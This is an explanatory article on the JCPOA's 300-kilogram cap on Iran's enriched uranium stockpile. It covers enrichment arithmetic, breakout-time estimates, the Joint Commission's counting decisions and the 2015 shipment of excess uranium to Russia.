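# The 300-kilogram cap on Iran's enriched uranium and the material left out of the count

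## Why a nuclear deal limited a stockpile

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement on its nuclear programme, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear activities, and the other parties lifted economic sanctions in return. One limit capped Iran's enriched uranium for 15 years at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. A dispute followed over what belonged in the count. Proposals to limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence raise the same question about which chips and training runs to count.

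### Enrichment

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, a slightly lighter isotope (the same element with fewer neutrons) that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in a uranium bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that turns to gas at modest temperatures. They feed the gas into centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall while the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators pipe many together into cascades, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. A cascade produces enriched uranium and a waste stream, called tails, that still holds some uranium-235.

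According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, nuclear power plants typically use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, research reactors can use fuel at 20%, and weapons typically contain about 90%, the level usually meant by "weapon grade". Low-enriched uranium (LEU) is richer than natural uranium but below 20%, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) is 20% or above. The negotiators used the same 20% threshold in the deal's technical annex, published as *Annex I* by the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service.

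These percentages are a poor guide to the work between them, because by the time uranium reaches 3.67%, the centrifuges have already removed most of the uranium-238 that must come out to reach 90%. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven of them uranium-235, and loses none of the seven, it has to remove about 810 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.67% and only about 180 more to reach 90%.

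Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). To turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails, a plant needs

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in product, tails and feed. Suppose that the product is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, and that the tails still hold 0.3%. Starting from natural uranium, the job takes about 5,360 SWU. Starting from uranium at 3.67%, it takes about 1,920, so some 64% of the work is already done. The share rises to nearly three-quarters if the operator is more wasteful in the second step and leaves as much uranium-235 in those tails as natural uranium contains. For feed at 20% the same formula gives about 90%, which agrees with the share in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates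 in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Totals vary with the assumptions: Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, use about 4,000 SWU for one bomb's worth.

### Breakout time and the significant quantity

Breakout time is the time a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one nuclear weapon. For Iran the term nearly always refers to enriched uranium, because Iran had a working centrifuge programme and no plant for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Breakout time depends on how much enrichment capacity the country has, how much uranium it can feed into its centrifuges, and how enriched that uranium already is.

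"Enough" uranium for a bomb usually means the significant quantity, a figure set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines it as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium (HEU), the amount is 25 kg of uranium-235. Writers often shorten this to 25 kg of HEU, as the Arms Control Association does, but it takes 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90% to supply 25 kg of uranium-235, and much more at lower enrichment. For low-enriched uranium (LEU), the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

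The significant quantity is a planning number for inspectors, who aim to visit often enough that nobody can divert that much between visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common habit of treating it as the minimum for a bomb. He points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg, and that halving the IAEA's figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, which member states would have to fund. The IAEA's figure for LEU, 75 kg of uranium-235, is also well above the minimum. In the calculation above, LEU containing about 27 kg of uranium-235 is enough feed for one bomb's worth of HEU.

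A limit on centrifuges alone cannot hold breakout time steady, because the same machines reach weapon grade sooner when they start from enriched uranium. On the assumptions above, one bomb's worth takes about 740 kg of uranium at 3.67%, or some 1,100 kg of UF6. The cap of 300 kg of UF6, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium by an IAEA conversion that the Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes, is a little over a quarter of that. A country holding the full 740 kg would need another 1,920 SWU to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. A country holding only the capped stock would need about 4,400, because it would have to enrich natural uranium to make up the rest. If a given set of centrifuges needed twelve months to break out from the capped stock, it would need a little over five from the larger one. Without the cap, Iran could have kept to its permitted number of machines and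 still shortened its breakout time every year by keeping the enriched uranium they produced. A cap on the stockpile alone would also fail, since a large enough plant can start from natural uranium and still finish quickly. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* credits the breakout time of more than a year to the two limits in combination.

Before an interim deal in November 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Iran was then running more than 10,000 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges. It had built up about 200 kg of gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one weapon after further enrichment, and enough gas at 3.67% for about half a dozen. Under the JCPOA, the Obama administration's estimate rose to about twelve months. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would have needed "probably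 less than one week".

Breakout time covers only the enrichment of uranium gas (UF6). A bomb-maker must still turn the gas into metal, machine a core, and build a working device around it. Estimates also vary with guesses about how many centrifuges would fail and how long it would take to rearrange the cascades. A more serious objection is that the one-year figure assumes a breakout in Iran's declared plants, which inspectors monitored, whereas the US government long judged that Iran would more likely use secret ones. American officials knew this and used the measure anyway. One State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that it had helped to structure the negotiation over enrichment and had also been useful in "explaining the deal and selling it politically". Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council under Obama, wrote that the year was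 meant to leave time for an international response.

If the cap exists to lengthen breakout time, enriched uranium matters to the extent that Iran could get it back into a centrifuge as UF6 within that time. UF6 in a cylinder clearly counts, but it is debatable whether a finished fuel rod or a trace of uranium in a drum of laboratory waste should.

### Parties, dates and the IAEA's role

Iran negotiated the deal with a group that diplomats called the E3/EU+3: France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the EU, China, Russia and the United States. The UN Security Council endorsed the text in *Resolution 2231 (2015)* six days after the parties concluded it. The deal took formal effect on 18 October 2015, "Adoption Day", and Iran started to cut back its programme. On Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps, and the first and largest round of sanctions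 relief began.

The deal's designers meant the cap on the stockpile to outlast the ten-year limit on centrifuges. Counting from Implementation Day in January 2016, the 300 kg cap and the 3.67% ceiling on enrichment were due to last fifteen years, until January 2031. The limit of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium at the Natanz plant was due to end in January 2026. Before the deal, Iran had installed more than 16,000 centrifuges at Natanz and about 3,000 more at Fordow, an underground site where it agreed to stop enriching. According to the Congressional Research Service, breakout time would have begun to shrink once the restrictions started to expire in 2026. The Arms Control Association expected agreed limits on advanced machines to hold overall capacity level through the thirteenth year.

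None of this lasted as long as planned. President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and Iran exceeded the cap in 2019.

The parties assigned the measuring to the IAEA. The Security Council asked the agency's Director General to verify Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted and to report regularly to the Council and the agency's Board of Governors. Iran agreed to give inspectors daily access to Natanz on request, allow instruments that continuously measured enrichment levels, and accept a pool of 130 to 150 designated inspectors. The IAEA could weigh and sample material and publish a total, but it had no vote on what the total should include. Its position is much weaker today. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), issued in June, covers Iran's safeguards agreement and Security Council resolutions, as the Board had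 requested the previous November. In September 2026, the EU told the Board in the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that Iran had completely suspended its cooperation with the agency.

### The Joint Commission

Questions of interpretation went to a Joint Commission of the parties, with one member for each of the seven states and one for the EU, whose foreign policy chief also served as coordinator. Under *Annex IV*, published by the EEAS, the Commission was to meet every quarter, and any member could call a meeting, normally to be held within a week.

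The Joint Commission reviewed designs for the reactor that Iran was to rebuild at Arak, ruled on requests to develop new centrifuges and on proposed nuclear sales to Iran, and heard complaints that a party was not keeping its commitments. Two of its other functions matter directly for the count. At Iran's request, it could approve a finding that fuel assemblies made in Iran, and their intermediate products, "cannot be readily reconverted into UF6", in which case they would not count against the cap. It could also "consult and provide guidance on other implementation matters", wording broad enough to cover almost any question about the stockpile that the deal had left open.

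Each member had one vote, and the Commission decided by consensus. Iran could therefore block any reading of the cap that it thought too strict, and the United States or any other member could block an exemption that it thought too generous. The negotiators made an exception to consensus for disputes over access to undeclared sites, but not for disputes over the stockpile. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access to an undeclared site that the agency found suspicious, five of the eight members could decide what Iran had to do, even if Iran and two others objected.

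A party that failed to get its way over the stockpile had only one other option, which was to file a complaint that the Commission would have 15 days to resolve. After that, it could take the matter to foreign ministers or to a three-person advisory board, whose opinion was not binding, and finally to the Security Council. There the old UN sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and Iran had stated that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying. This risk gave the parties a strong incentive to settle questions about a few kilograms by guidance.

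The public text of the deal settled how to treat some classes of material, most clearly by excluding Russian-made fuel for Russian-supplied reactors from the cap. It had no rule for enriched uranium in waste, in laboratory contamination or stuck inside plant equipment. Iran had all of these, and the Commission's eight members had to decide by consensus how much of it to leave out. Their proceedings were confidential to the parties and any observers they invited, unless the Commission decided to publish them.

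## How the 300 kilograms were defined

Paragraph 56 of *Annex I*, as published by the EEAS, commits Iran to maintaining "a total enriched uranium stockpile of no more than 300 kg" of UF6 enriched to at most 3.67%, "or the equivalent in different chemical forms", for 15 years. The annex does not define "total" or "equivalent", so the parties and the IAEA had to work out what the words covered.

### The wording of paragraph 56

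On a plain reading, "total" covers all of Iran's enriched uranium, including gas in cylinders, oxide powder, pellets, and material still moving through a plant. IAEA (2025) lists checking in-process uranium at the enrichment plants among the agency's tasks under paragraph 56. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal written before it took effect, read the limit as also covering scrap and waste. Iran's newest research centrifuges added nothing to the total, because Iran had to recombine their enriched and depleted streams through welded pipes, leaving no enriched product. The annex exempts some reactor fuel but sets no minimum quantity, so on the wording alone even a few grams in a laboratory flask belonged in the total.

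Because the cap covers uranium enriched "up to 3.67%", a kilogram at 2% uses up as much of the allowance as a kilogram at 3.67%. Paragraph 56 gives no way to convert a kilogram of richer uranium, at 20% for example, into a larger number of kilograms at 3.67%. Separate terms barred Iran from enriching above 3.67% and required it to make its existing oxide at 5% to 20% into fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor, send it abroad, or dilute it to 3.67% or less. The annex does allow for different enrichments of heavy water, which is water rich in the hydrogen isotope deuterium that some reactors need. It puts Iran's requirement at 130 tonnes of nuclear-grade heavy water "or its equivalent in different enrichments". For uranium, it allows only for different chemical forms.

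Because Iran had to "maintain" the stock below the limit, the cap applied every day for 15 years, not as a yearly average. This was demanding because Iran could keep enriching. *Reconciling the 300 kg Cap with Iran's Monthly Production* (2015), by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that about 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges would produce about 100 kg of enriched UF6 a month. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* gave a higher estimate of 1,400 to 2,000 kg a year, of slightly less enriched gas. At either rate, Iran would go from no stock to the limit in two or three months.

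Paragraph 57 let Iran get rid of the excess by diluting the gas to the level of natural uranium or by selling it abroad in return for natural uranium. The Bipartisan Policy Center expected exports to cause trouble because Iran would pass 300 kg while building up a commercially worthwhile load. The Institute thought dilution was more reliable, because Iran had already diluted more highly enriched gas and few buyers would want such a small supply. It concluded that any excess would be deliberate, since Iran could always dilute the gas or stop the centrifuges. An official on the E3/EU+3 side told the Institute that he or she could not imagine Iran reaching 400 to 500 kg without the return of sanctions.

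### 300 kg of gas, 202.8 kg of uranium

A molecule of UF6 has one uranium atom and six fluorine atoms. The standard atomic weights are about 238.03 for uranium and 19.00 for fluorine, so the molecule weighs 352.03 and is 67.6% uranium by weight. 300 kg of UF6 therefore contains 202.8 kg of uranium. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2017) gives the 202.8 kg figure and the same basis for it.

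The IAEA took "equivalent" to mean an equal mass of uranium. The 202.8 kg of uranium in 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (UF6) could therefore be held as about 230 kg of uranium dioxide (UO2), the compound in most reactor fuel, which is 88.1% uranium. It could also be held as about 239 kg of triuranium octoxide (U3O8), the oxide Iran used for its research reactor fuel, which is 84.8% uranium. In February 2017 the agency reported a stock of 101.7 kg of uranium, the total in gas, oxide, fuel rods and assemblies, process lines and scrap. The 53.6 kg listed as UF6 was the uranium in about 79 kg of gas.

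Enriched uranium is less useful for further enrichment as oxide than as UF6 gas, because the oxide must first be converted back to UF6. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran LEU Explanation Falls Short* (2015) acknowledged that the intermediate products at Iran's oxide powder plant were less useful for a breakout than the gas, but said Iran would still have to remove or dilute nearly all of them to meet the cap. Conversion was also incomplete. According to *Uranium*, Iran had fed 53 kg of low-enriched UF6 into conversion by late 2013 and obtained 27.2 kg of UO2, where complete conversion would have given about 41 kg. Because the cap covered uranium in any form, converting gas to powder did not reduce the amount counted, and uranium that did not end up as powder also counted until a ruling excluded it.

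The limit could be stated as 300 kg of UF6 gas or as the roughly 203 kg of uranium in that gas. The two figures caused a good deal of confusion, partly because the IAEA had changed its practice. Before the deal, it reported Iran's low-enriched stock by the mass of the gas. IAEA (2014), for example, gives 8,290.3 kg of UF6 enriched up to 5%, which holds about 5,600 kg of uranium. After Implementation Day it reported the mass of the uranium alone, while the limit in the deal stayed in kilograms of gas. The February 2017 figure of 101.7 kg of uranium was therefore almost exactly half the cap. NEWS.am (2017) described it as three times less than the 300 kg threshold, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran* compared it with a limit of "300 kilograms of uranium". A Reuters report carried by Azernews (2017) correctly gave the cap as roughly 203 kg.

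The error from confusing the weight of uranium hexafluoride gas with the weight of the uranium in it grows with the stock. Arms Control Association (2022) compares uranium with uranium and finds that 2,182 kg was about 11 times the cap. Dividing by 300, the cap's weight as gas, would give about seven. Newspapers made the same mistake in 2008, when they reported that Iran had 630 kg of enriched uranium, which was the weight of the gas. NIAC's *Has Iran Achieved a Nuclear Weapons Breakout Capability?* (2008) passed on the Institute's correction that the gas held about 425 kg of uranium. A bomb would take 700 to 800 kg, so Iran was still some 275 to 375 kg short.

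Even careful calculations can confuse the mass of UF6 with the mass of the uranium in it. *Coming Up Short*, a Strategic Simplicity newsletter post with a deliberately crude model of the JCPOA, starts Iran with 300 kg of material at 3.67%, but its equations use the mass of uranium. In the model, Iran has enough 3.67% feed for a weapon at the end of the seventh month. If the 300 kg is meant to be the deal's UF6, the model should start with 203 kg of uranium, and the 97 kg difference is about a month of its modeled production.

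### Why the negotiators chose 300 kg

The American side worked out the limit in kilograms from a required breakout time. In an account in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, the US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, described a one-year breakout time as one of President Obama's key requirements. He and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, found common ground on it in technical talks. Moniz wrote in The Forward's *Negotiator Breaks Down Science of Iran Nuclear Deal* that he had drawn on analysis by experts at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

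For much of 2014 analysts debated how far a smaller stock could substitute for fewer centrifuges. That June, David Albright, who led the Institute for Science and International Security, and Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, published estimates that with 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges Iran would need six months for a breakout if it had a stock of 1,000 kg and close to a year if it had none. ZNetwork's *U.S. Demand for Deep Centrifuge Cut Is a Diplomatic Ploy* used these numbers to argue that Washington had no need to insist on deep cuts in centrifuges, because Iran was willing to give up the stock. But Albright and Heinonen had warned against allowing more than 4,000 centrifuges in exchange for a smaller stock. Albright (2014) told the Senate that December that a one-year breakout required large reductions in both.

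By February 2015 the press was reporting that the United States would accept between 4,000 and 6,500 working centrifuges. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critical essay, noted that there were only two ways to get a nominal one-year breakout time with that many centrifuges, one of which was to reduce the stock of enriched uranium. The framework the parties announced in April included the 300 kg figure.

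Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* treats one SWU a year as a reasonable average for an IR-1, consistent with the administration's estimate. The separative-work formula implies that, at that rate, 5,060 IR-1s would take nearly 13 months to produce one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium. Starting with 300 kg of enriched UF6 would cut that to about ten and a half months, 600 kg to a little over eight, and 1,000 kg to a little over five. Each extra 100 kg shortens the time by about three weeks. Rearranging the cascades for higher enrichment would add time, and could bring the ten and a half months up to about a year.

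On these figures, an empty store would have added only two months to the breakout time. Iran also could not have kept it empty while the plant ran, since the plant produced about 100 kg a month. The 300 kg allowance gave Iran roughly three months' output as working room and kept the breakout estimate near a year. This is an inference from the arithmetic. In The Iran Primer's *Moniz on Science of Iran Deal*, Moniz credits the 98% cut in the stock with "a significant extension" of breakout time but does not explain why the parties chose 300 rather than 250 or 400. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* also had to reason backwards, concluding that if officials promised a year, they must have calculated that 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg gave a year.

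The capped stock was small compared with the amount needed for a bomb. At 3.67% enrichment, 202.8 kg of uranium contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, or 30% of the 25 kg in a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Iran could reach that 30% only by recovering all the uranium-235. Leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste stream reduces the share to 27%. Leaving 1.5%, as *Strategic Simplicity* assumes, saves centrifuge time but uses more feed, and reduces the share to about a fifth. The 7.4 kg is a tenth of the 75 kg that the IAEA uses for low-enriched uranium. Reuters' *The atomic restrictions imposed by the Iran nuclear deal* (2019) quotes the American summary that the stock fell from enough for about ten weapons to less than enough for one.

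Several analysts doubted that the breakout time was a full year. Salehi had said in 2014 that IR-1s yielded just under two SWU in practice. An analyst at the Washington Institute assumed that Salehi was measuring the work in kilograms of UF6, converted the figure to 1.3 SWU in kilograms of uranium, and estimated a breakout time of seven or eight months. The formula also gives about eight months for the capped stock at 1.3 SWU per machine. Centrifuge performance, which the cap did not limit, therefore affected the estimate more than an extra 100 kg of gas would have. Tom Plant, who directed nuclear policy at the British defence institute RUSI, said in its *Iran Nuclear Deal* that exceeding 300 kg was "technically meaningful when combined with all other restrictions", including those on the number and performance of centrifuges.

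In the deal's later years, the cap's effect would also have depended on Iran's enrichment capacity. Enriching 202.8 kg of uranium to 3.67% takes about 940 SWU, or ten weeks' work for 5,060 IR-1s. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that a four-week breakout with the same stock would take 13 times that capacity. A plant of that size could do the 940 SWU in five days. The cap would still have kept Iran from holding enough feed for a full bomb. *Uranium* predicted that the cap would slow the fall in breakout time between years 11 and 15, when Iran planned to bring in centrifuges three to five times as powerful. Some of its contributors expected a breakout time of two to three months by year 15, while others expected a few weeks.

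### What a count by mass hides

Mass is only a rough guide to how close a uranium stock is to a bomb. For 202.8 kg of uranium at different enrichments, the table gives the uranium-235 content and the separative work needed to produce it from natural uranium, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the tails. The last two columns give the mass of uranium Iran could have held at each enrichment if the negotiators had capped uranium-235 or separative work at the level of the 3.67% stock.

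| Enrichment | Uranium-235 in 202.8 kg | Work already done on 202.8 kg | Mass allowed under a uranium-235 cap | Mass allowed under a separative-work cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.1 kg | 340 SWU | 372 kg | 556 kg |
| 3.67% | 7.4 kg | 940 SWU | 202.8 kg | 202.8 kg |
| 5% | 10.1 kg | 1,460 SWU | 149 kg | 131 kg |
| 20% | 40.6 kg | 7,770 SWU | 37 kg | 25 kg |
| 60% | 122 kg | 25,400 SWU | 12.4 kg | 7.5 kg |

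The ban on enriching above 3.67% made it safe to count the stockpile by mass. As long as Iran observed the ban, the 202.8 kg of uranium allowed under the cap could never contain more than 7.4 kg of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, the same mass would contain nearly five significant quantities. Counting material enriched to less than 3.67% by mass only made the cap stricter than it needed to be.

Once Iran had broken that ban, its total stock could shrink even as its enrichment advanced. According to Punja's report for the defence publisher Janes, *IAEA again highlights Iranian nuclear concerns*, the agency found in September 2021 that Iran's stock had fallen by 799.7 kg, to 2,441.3 kg, because Iran had used uranium at up to 2% to make uranium at up to 5%. If a plant feeds in 100 kg at 2% and strips the waste to the natural level, it gets about 30 kg at 5%. The waste no longer counts as enriched,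 so the mass falls by 70%. The amount of uranium-235 also falls, from 2 kg to 1.5 kg. Of the three measures, only separative work rises, from 170 SWU to about 216, because the remaining uranium is closer to weapon grade.

Partly diluting enriched uranium takes it further from weapons grade but increases the mass counted toward the cap. Mixing 100 kg at 3.67% with 130 kg of natural uranium, for example, makes 230 kg at 2%. Under paragraph 57, Iran had to dilute its excess gas all the way to natural uranium, which did not count toward the cap.

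A total in kilograms can also obscure the most important material in a stockpile. CFJC Today's *Iran increased stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium before Israeli attack* (2025) reported that the IAEA estimated Iran's stockpile on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. That 440.9 kg was less than a twentieth of the mass, but if all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, over ten times the significant quantity.

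A cap of 7.4 kg of uranium-235 would have corrected part of this, with only modest extra measurement for most of the stock, because inspectors already had to check enrichment to enforce the 3.67% ceiling. Scrap and residues would have been harder to measure, because batches of different enrichment mix and inspectors can learn little about the rest from one sample. Negotiating the cap would have been a bigger problem. A uranium-235 cap alone would have let Iran hold about 8 kg of uranium at 90%, so the parties would still have needed the ceiling, and the new unit would have gained them little while Iran kept to that ceiling. It would also have let Iran keep 372 kg at 2%, a concession the other side had no reason to offer.

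Separative work is the best guide to breakout time because it measures the work that remains. It is also the hardest of the three to write into a treaty, since nobody can weigh or sample it. The parties would have had to calculate it from mass and enrichment, using an agreed figure for the tails. The capped stock represents about 940 SWU with 0.3% left in the tails and about 790 with 0.4%. As Salehi's remark showed, the unit is ambiguous in the same way as the cap, because engineers can express it in kilograms of uranium or of UF6. To convert the work into months, the parties would have had to agree on how much each centrifuge did in a year. They left that to a separate procedure for measuring centrifuge performance, which paragraph 55 required them to agree on by Implementation Day.

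## The December 2015 shipment to Russia

When the deal took formal effect in October 2015, Iran held more than forty times as much enriched uranium as the cap would allow. Iran sent most of the excess to Russia by sea on 28 December, nineteen days before Implementation Day.

### What Iran held in November 2015

In November 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran had produced 16,141.6 kg of UF6 enriched up to 5% since it began enriching, but only 8,305.6 kg of this was still gas. Iran had fed 3,436.8 kg back into its centrifuges to make uranium enriched up to 20%. It had put another 4,334 kg into the Enriched UO2 Powder Plant (EUPP) at Esfahan, which turned the gas into oxide powder for fuel, and 53 kg into a small conversion experiment. These four amounts add up to about 12 kg less than the production total.

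Iran had also made 447.8 kg of UF6 enriched to up to 20%. It had diluted 110 kg of that, converted 337.2 kg to oxide for Tehran Research Reactor (TRR) fuel, and kept 0.6 kg as reference samples. Making the fuel produced a lot of scrap, and Iran recycled much of it, so the agency's figures count some of the uranium more than once. The table removes the double counting and gives every quantity as uranium mass. The last row is the 227.6 kg of uranium that Iran converted to oxide, minus the fuel, powder and scrap.

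| Material | Enrichment | Uranium |
|---|---|---|
| UF6 gas | up to 5% | 5,615 kg |
| Oxide powder from the EUPP | up to 5% | 2,330 kg |
| Material still in process at the EUPP | up to 5% | 594 kg |
| Uranium used in the small conversion experiment | about 3.4% | 36 kg |
| Fuel items for the TRR | near 20% | 139 kg |
| Oxide powder not yet made into fuel | near 20% | 14 kg |
| Scrap | near 20% | 22 kg |
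| Material in process or in waste | near 20% | 53 kg |

The total is about 8,800 kg of uranium, against a cap of 202.8 kg. Reaching the cap required a 97.7% cut, consistent with the 98% that Moniz cited. The low-enriched part, enriched to roughly 3.5%, was enough feed for about eleven bombs, close to the ten in the American summary.

### Diluting or selling the excess

Iran had experience with dilution, the first of the two routes that paragraph 57 allowed. By November 2014 it had diluted about 4,118 kg of UF6 enriched up to 2% down to the natural level. Diluting the whole excess would have been a much bigger job. Mixing enriched uranium with natural uranium always leaves it above the natural level, so the operator has to use depleted uranium from the tails. Each kilogram at 3.5% needs nearly 7 kg of tails at 0.3%, so 8,300 kg, roughly what Iran had as gas and oxide, would need about 56 tonnes.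 Iran had more than enough tails, but much of the enriched uranium was already powder, which is harder to blend than gas.

To sell the excess, Iran had to sign a commercial contract with a foreign buyer and accept natural uranium in return. In the annex published by the EEAS, the E3/EU+3 agreed to help with the contract. Iran could also offer its excess to a fuel bank that the IAEA was setting up in Kazakhstan, once the bank opened.

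Paragraph 58 allowed Iran to export the near-20% oxide that it could not make into fuel plates, or to dilute it to 3.67%, but diluted material still counted toward the cap and dilution increased its mass. Diluting the 89 kg of powder, scrap and in-process material in the table with natural uranium would have produced about 580 kg at 3.67%, nearly three times the cap, so export was the only practical way to get rid of most of it.

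Iran would lose the enrichment work whether it sold the uranium or diluted it. At 3.5%, 8,300 kg of uranium represents about 36,000 SWU, or more than three and a half years' output from 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges at one SWU a year each. A buyer who paid only in natural uranium would give Iran back its raw material, in an amount that depended on how the contract measured a fair exchange. Paragraph 57 sets no exchange rate, and paragraph 58 specifies only "an equivalent amount of natural uranium". Matching the mass of the enriched uranium would take about 8 tonnes, matching its uranium-235 content would take 41 tonnes, and replacing the feed that Iran had used would take about 65. Dilution would also have left Iran with about 65 tonnes of natural uranium, so it had little reason to accept much less from a buyer unless the buyer added cash.

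### The shipment

Kerry (2015), in *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA*, announced that a ship had left Iran for Russia that day with "over 25,000 pounds of low-enriched uranium materials". UPI's *Iran hands over uranium stockpile to Russia* (2015) describes it as a Russian container ship. The Express Tribune's *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal* (2015) reports that Salehi announced the shipment for Iran and that the Russian foreign ministry then confirmed it.

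According to Kerry, the cargo included all of Iran's near-20% material that was not already in fuel plates for the TRR. He did not break the rest down by form, but the cargo's weight suggests that the ship carried nearly all the UF6 gas and nearly all the oxide powder. Kerry's figure of 25,000 pounds is about 11.3 tonnes, and World Nuclear News' *USA applauds Iran's uranium shipment to Russia* gives more than 11 tonnes. Iran's entire stock of enriched uranium weighed only 8.8 tonnes, so Kerry must have been counting the fluorine and oxygen too. The 8,305.6 kg of UF6 and all the oxide powder that the EUPP eventually produced, about 3,040 kg as UO2, add up to 11.3 tonnes. The match cannot be exact, because Iran kept some low-enriched material and the near-20% material added a little weight. Radio Zamaneh's *Top U.S. diplomat praises removal of enriched uranium from Iran* reports the figure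 as 11 tons of low-enriched uranium, which is more than Iran had.

*Iran Hands Over Stockpile of Enriched Uranium to Russia* (Sanger and Kramer, 2015) described the arrangement as technically a "fuel swap". Russia took the enriched uranium and supplied natural uranium in exchange. Kazakhstan also supplied some of the natural uranium, and both Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan helped with the shipment. Norway, which was not a party to the deal, provided what Kerry called "critical funding" and helped manage some of the transactions. Iran received the natural uranium as yellowcake, the concentrated ore that a conversion plant turns into UF6, according to Radio Zamaneh. Kerry did not say how many tonnes Iran received or how much Norway paid.

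Kerry also claimed that the shipment alone more than tripled Iran's breakout time, which had been two to three months. His claim is roughly consistent with the arithmetic. With 10,000 IR-1s at one SWU a year each, Iran would have needed about 2.3 months to produce enough material for a bomb if it started from uranium at 3.67% and left 0.3% in the tails. With only the capped stock, it would have needed a little over five months, slightly more than double. But before the shipment Iran had feed for eleven bombs, so it could have wasted some and left the tails at the natural level. That would have cut the time to about 1.8 months, in which case the shipment roughly tripled it. Iran then roughly doubled the breakout time again by cutting its working centrifuges to 5,060.

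Some of the press went further than Kerry. The headline of DW's *Iran ships out all uranium in major step for nuclear deal* (2015) was wrong, and UPI wrote that Iran no longer had the materials for a weapon even if it wanted one. Iran still had a large stock of natural UF6, which the deal did not limit. Chin and Lincy put it at 550 tons on Implementation Day, but that seems too high, because the IAEA gives 550 tonnes as the total Iran had ever produced at its conversion plant. Iran had fed about 183 tonnes of that into centrifuges and used 6 tonnes in tests at the EUPP, so about 360 tonnes remained. That was enough for about forty bombs, if Iran had the time and the centrifuges to enrich it.

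### What the IAEA confirmed

After the ship left, the IAEA still had to verify that Iran had met the cap. On 16 January 2016 it reported that Iran had no more than 300 kg of UF6 enriched to up to 3.67%, or the equivalent. It attributed this to "either downblending to natural uranium, or sale and delivery out of Iran", but did not say how much Iran had disposed of by each method. It also did not publish the size of the remaining stock, so outsiders could not tell how far below the cap Iran was.

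Iran did not enrich uranium at Natanz from 16 January until 23 January, which helped the inspectors because its centrifuges were adding nothing to the stock that week. In February the IAEA reported that the stock had stayed under the cap since Implementation Day.

Iran also kept enriched uranium that the published confirmation did not itemise. The largest identifiable part came from the EUPP, which had taken in gas containing about 2,924 kg of uranium. By 16 January the plant had turned 2,676 kg of that into UO2 powder, according to an IAEA report circulated in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016). It had produced 346 kg of uranium as powder in the roughly ten weeks since the previous measurement without taking in any new gas, which suggests that Iran was clearing out its equipment before the deadline. The other 248 kg of uranium fed into the plant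 had ended up in other forms, some of it still in the lines and tanks. That was more than the whole cap of 202.8 kg.

Kerry's claim that all the near-20% material outside fuel plates had left Iran was also slightly too strong. *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) reported that the Joint Commission had let Iran keep some in the form of laboratory contamination that the Commission judged unrecoverable. The finished TRR fuel stayed in Iran too, and Iran had irradiated all of it by Implementation Day.

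### When material counts as gone

Paragraph 57 required Iran to sell its excess enriched uranium and deliver it to the buyer. A signed contract for gas still at Natanz was not enough, and neither was gas stored abroad that Iran still owned. The December shipment met both conditions because Russia had taken the uranium out of Iran and Iran had received natural uranium in exchange.

Location matters more than ownership for breakout, because Iran cannot enrich uranium that is stored abroad. Location is also easier to check. Inspectors can weigh a cargo, seal it and record its departure, whereas to check ownership they would have to read contracts, which may have side terms. But ownership matters later, because Iran could ask for the return of any uranium it still owned abroad, and the country storing it would have to either refuse or help Iran exceed the cap.

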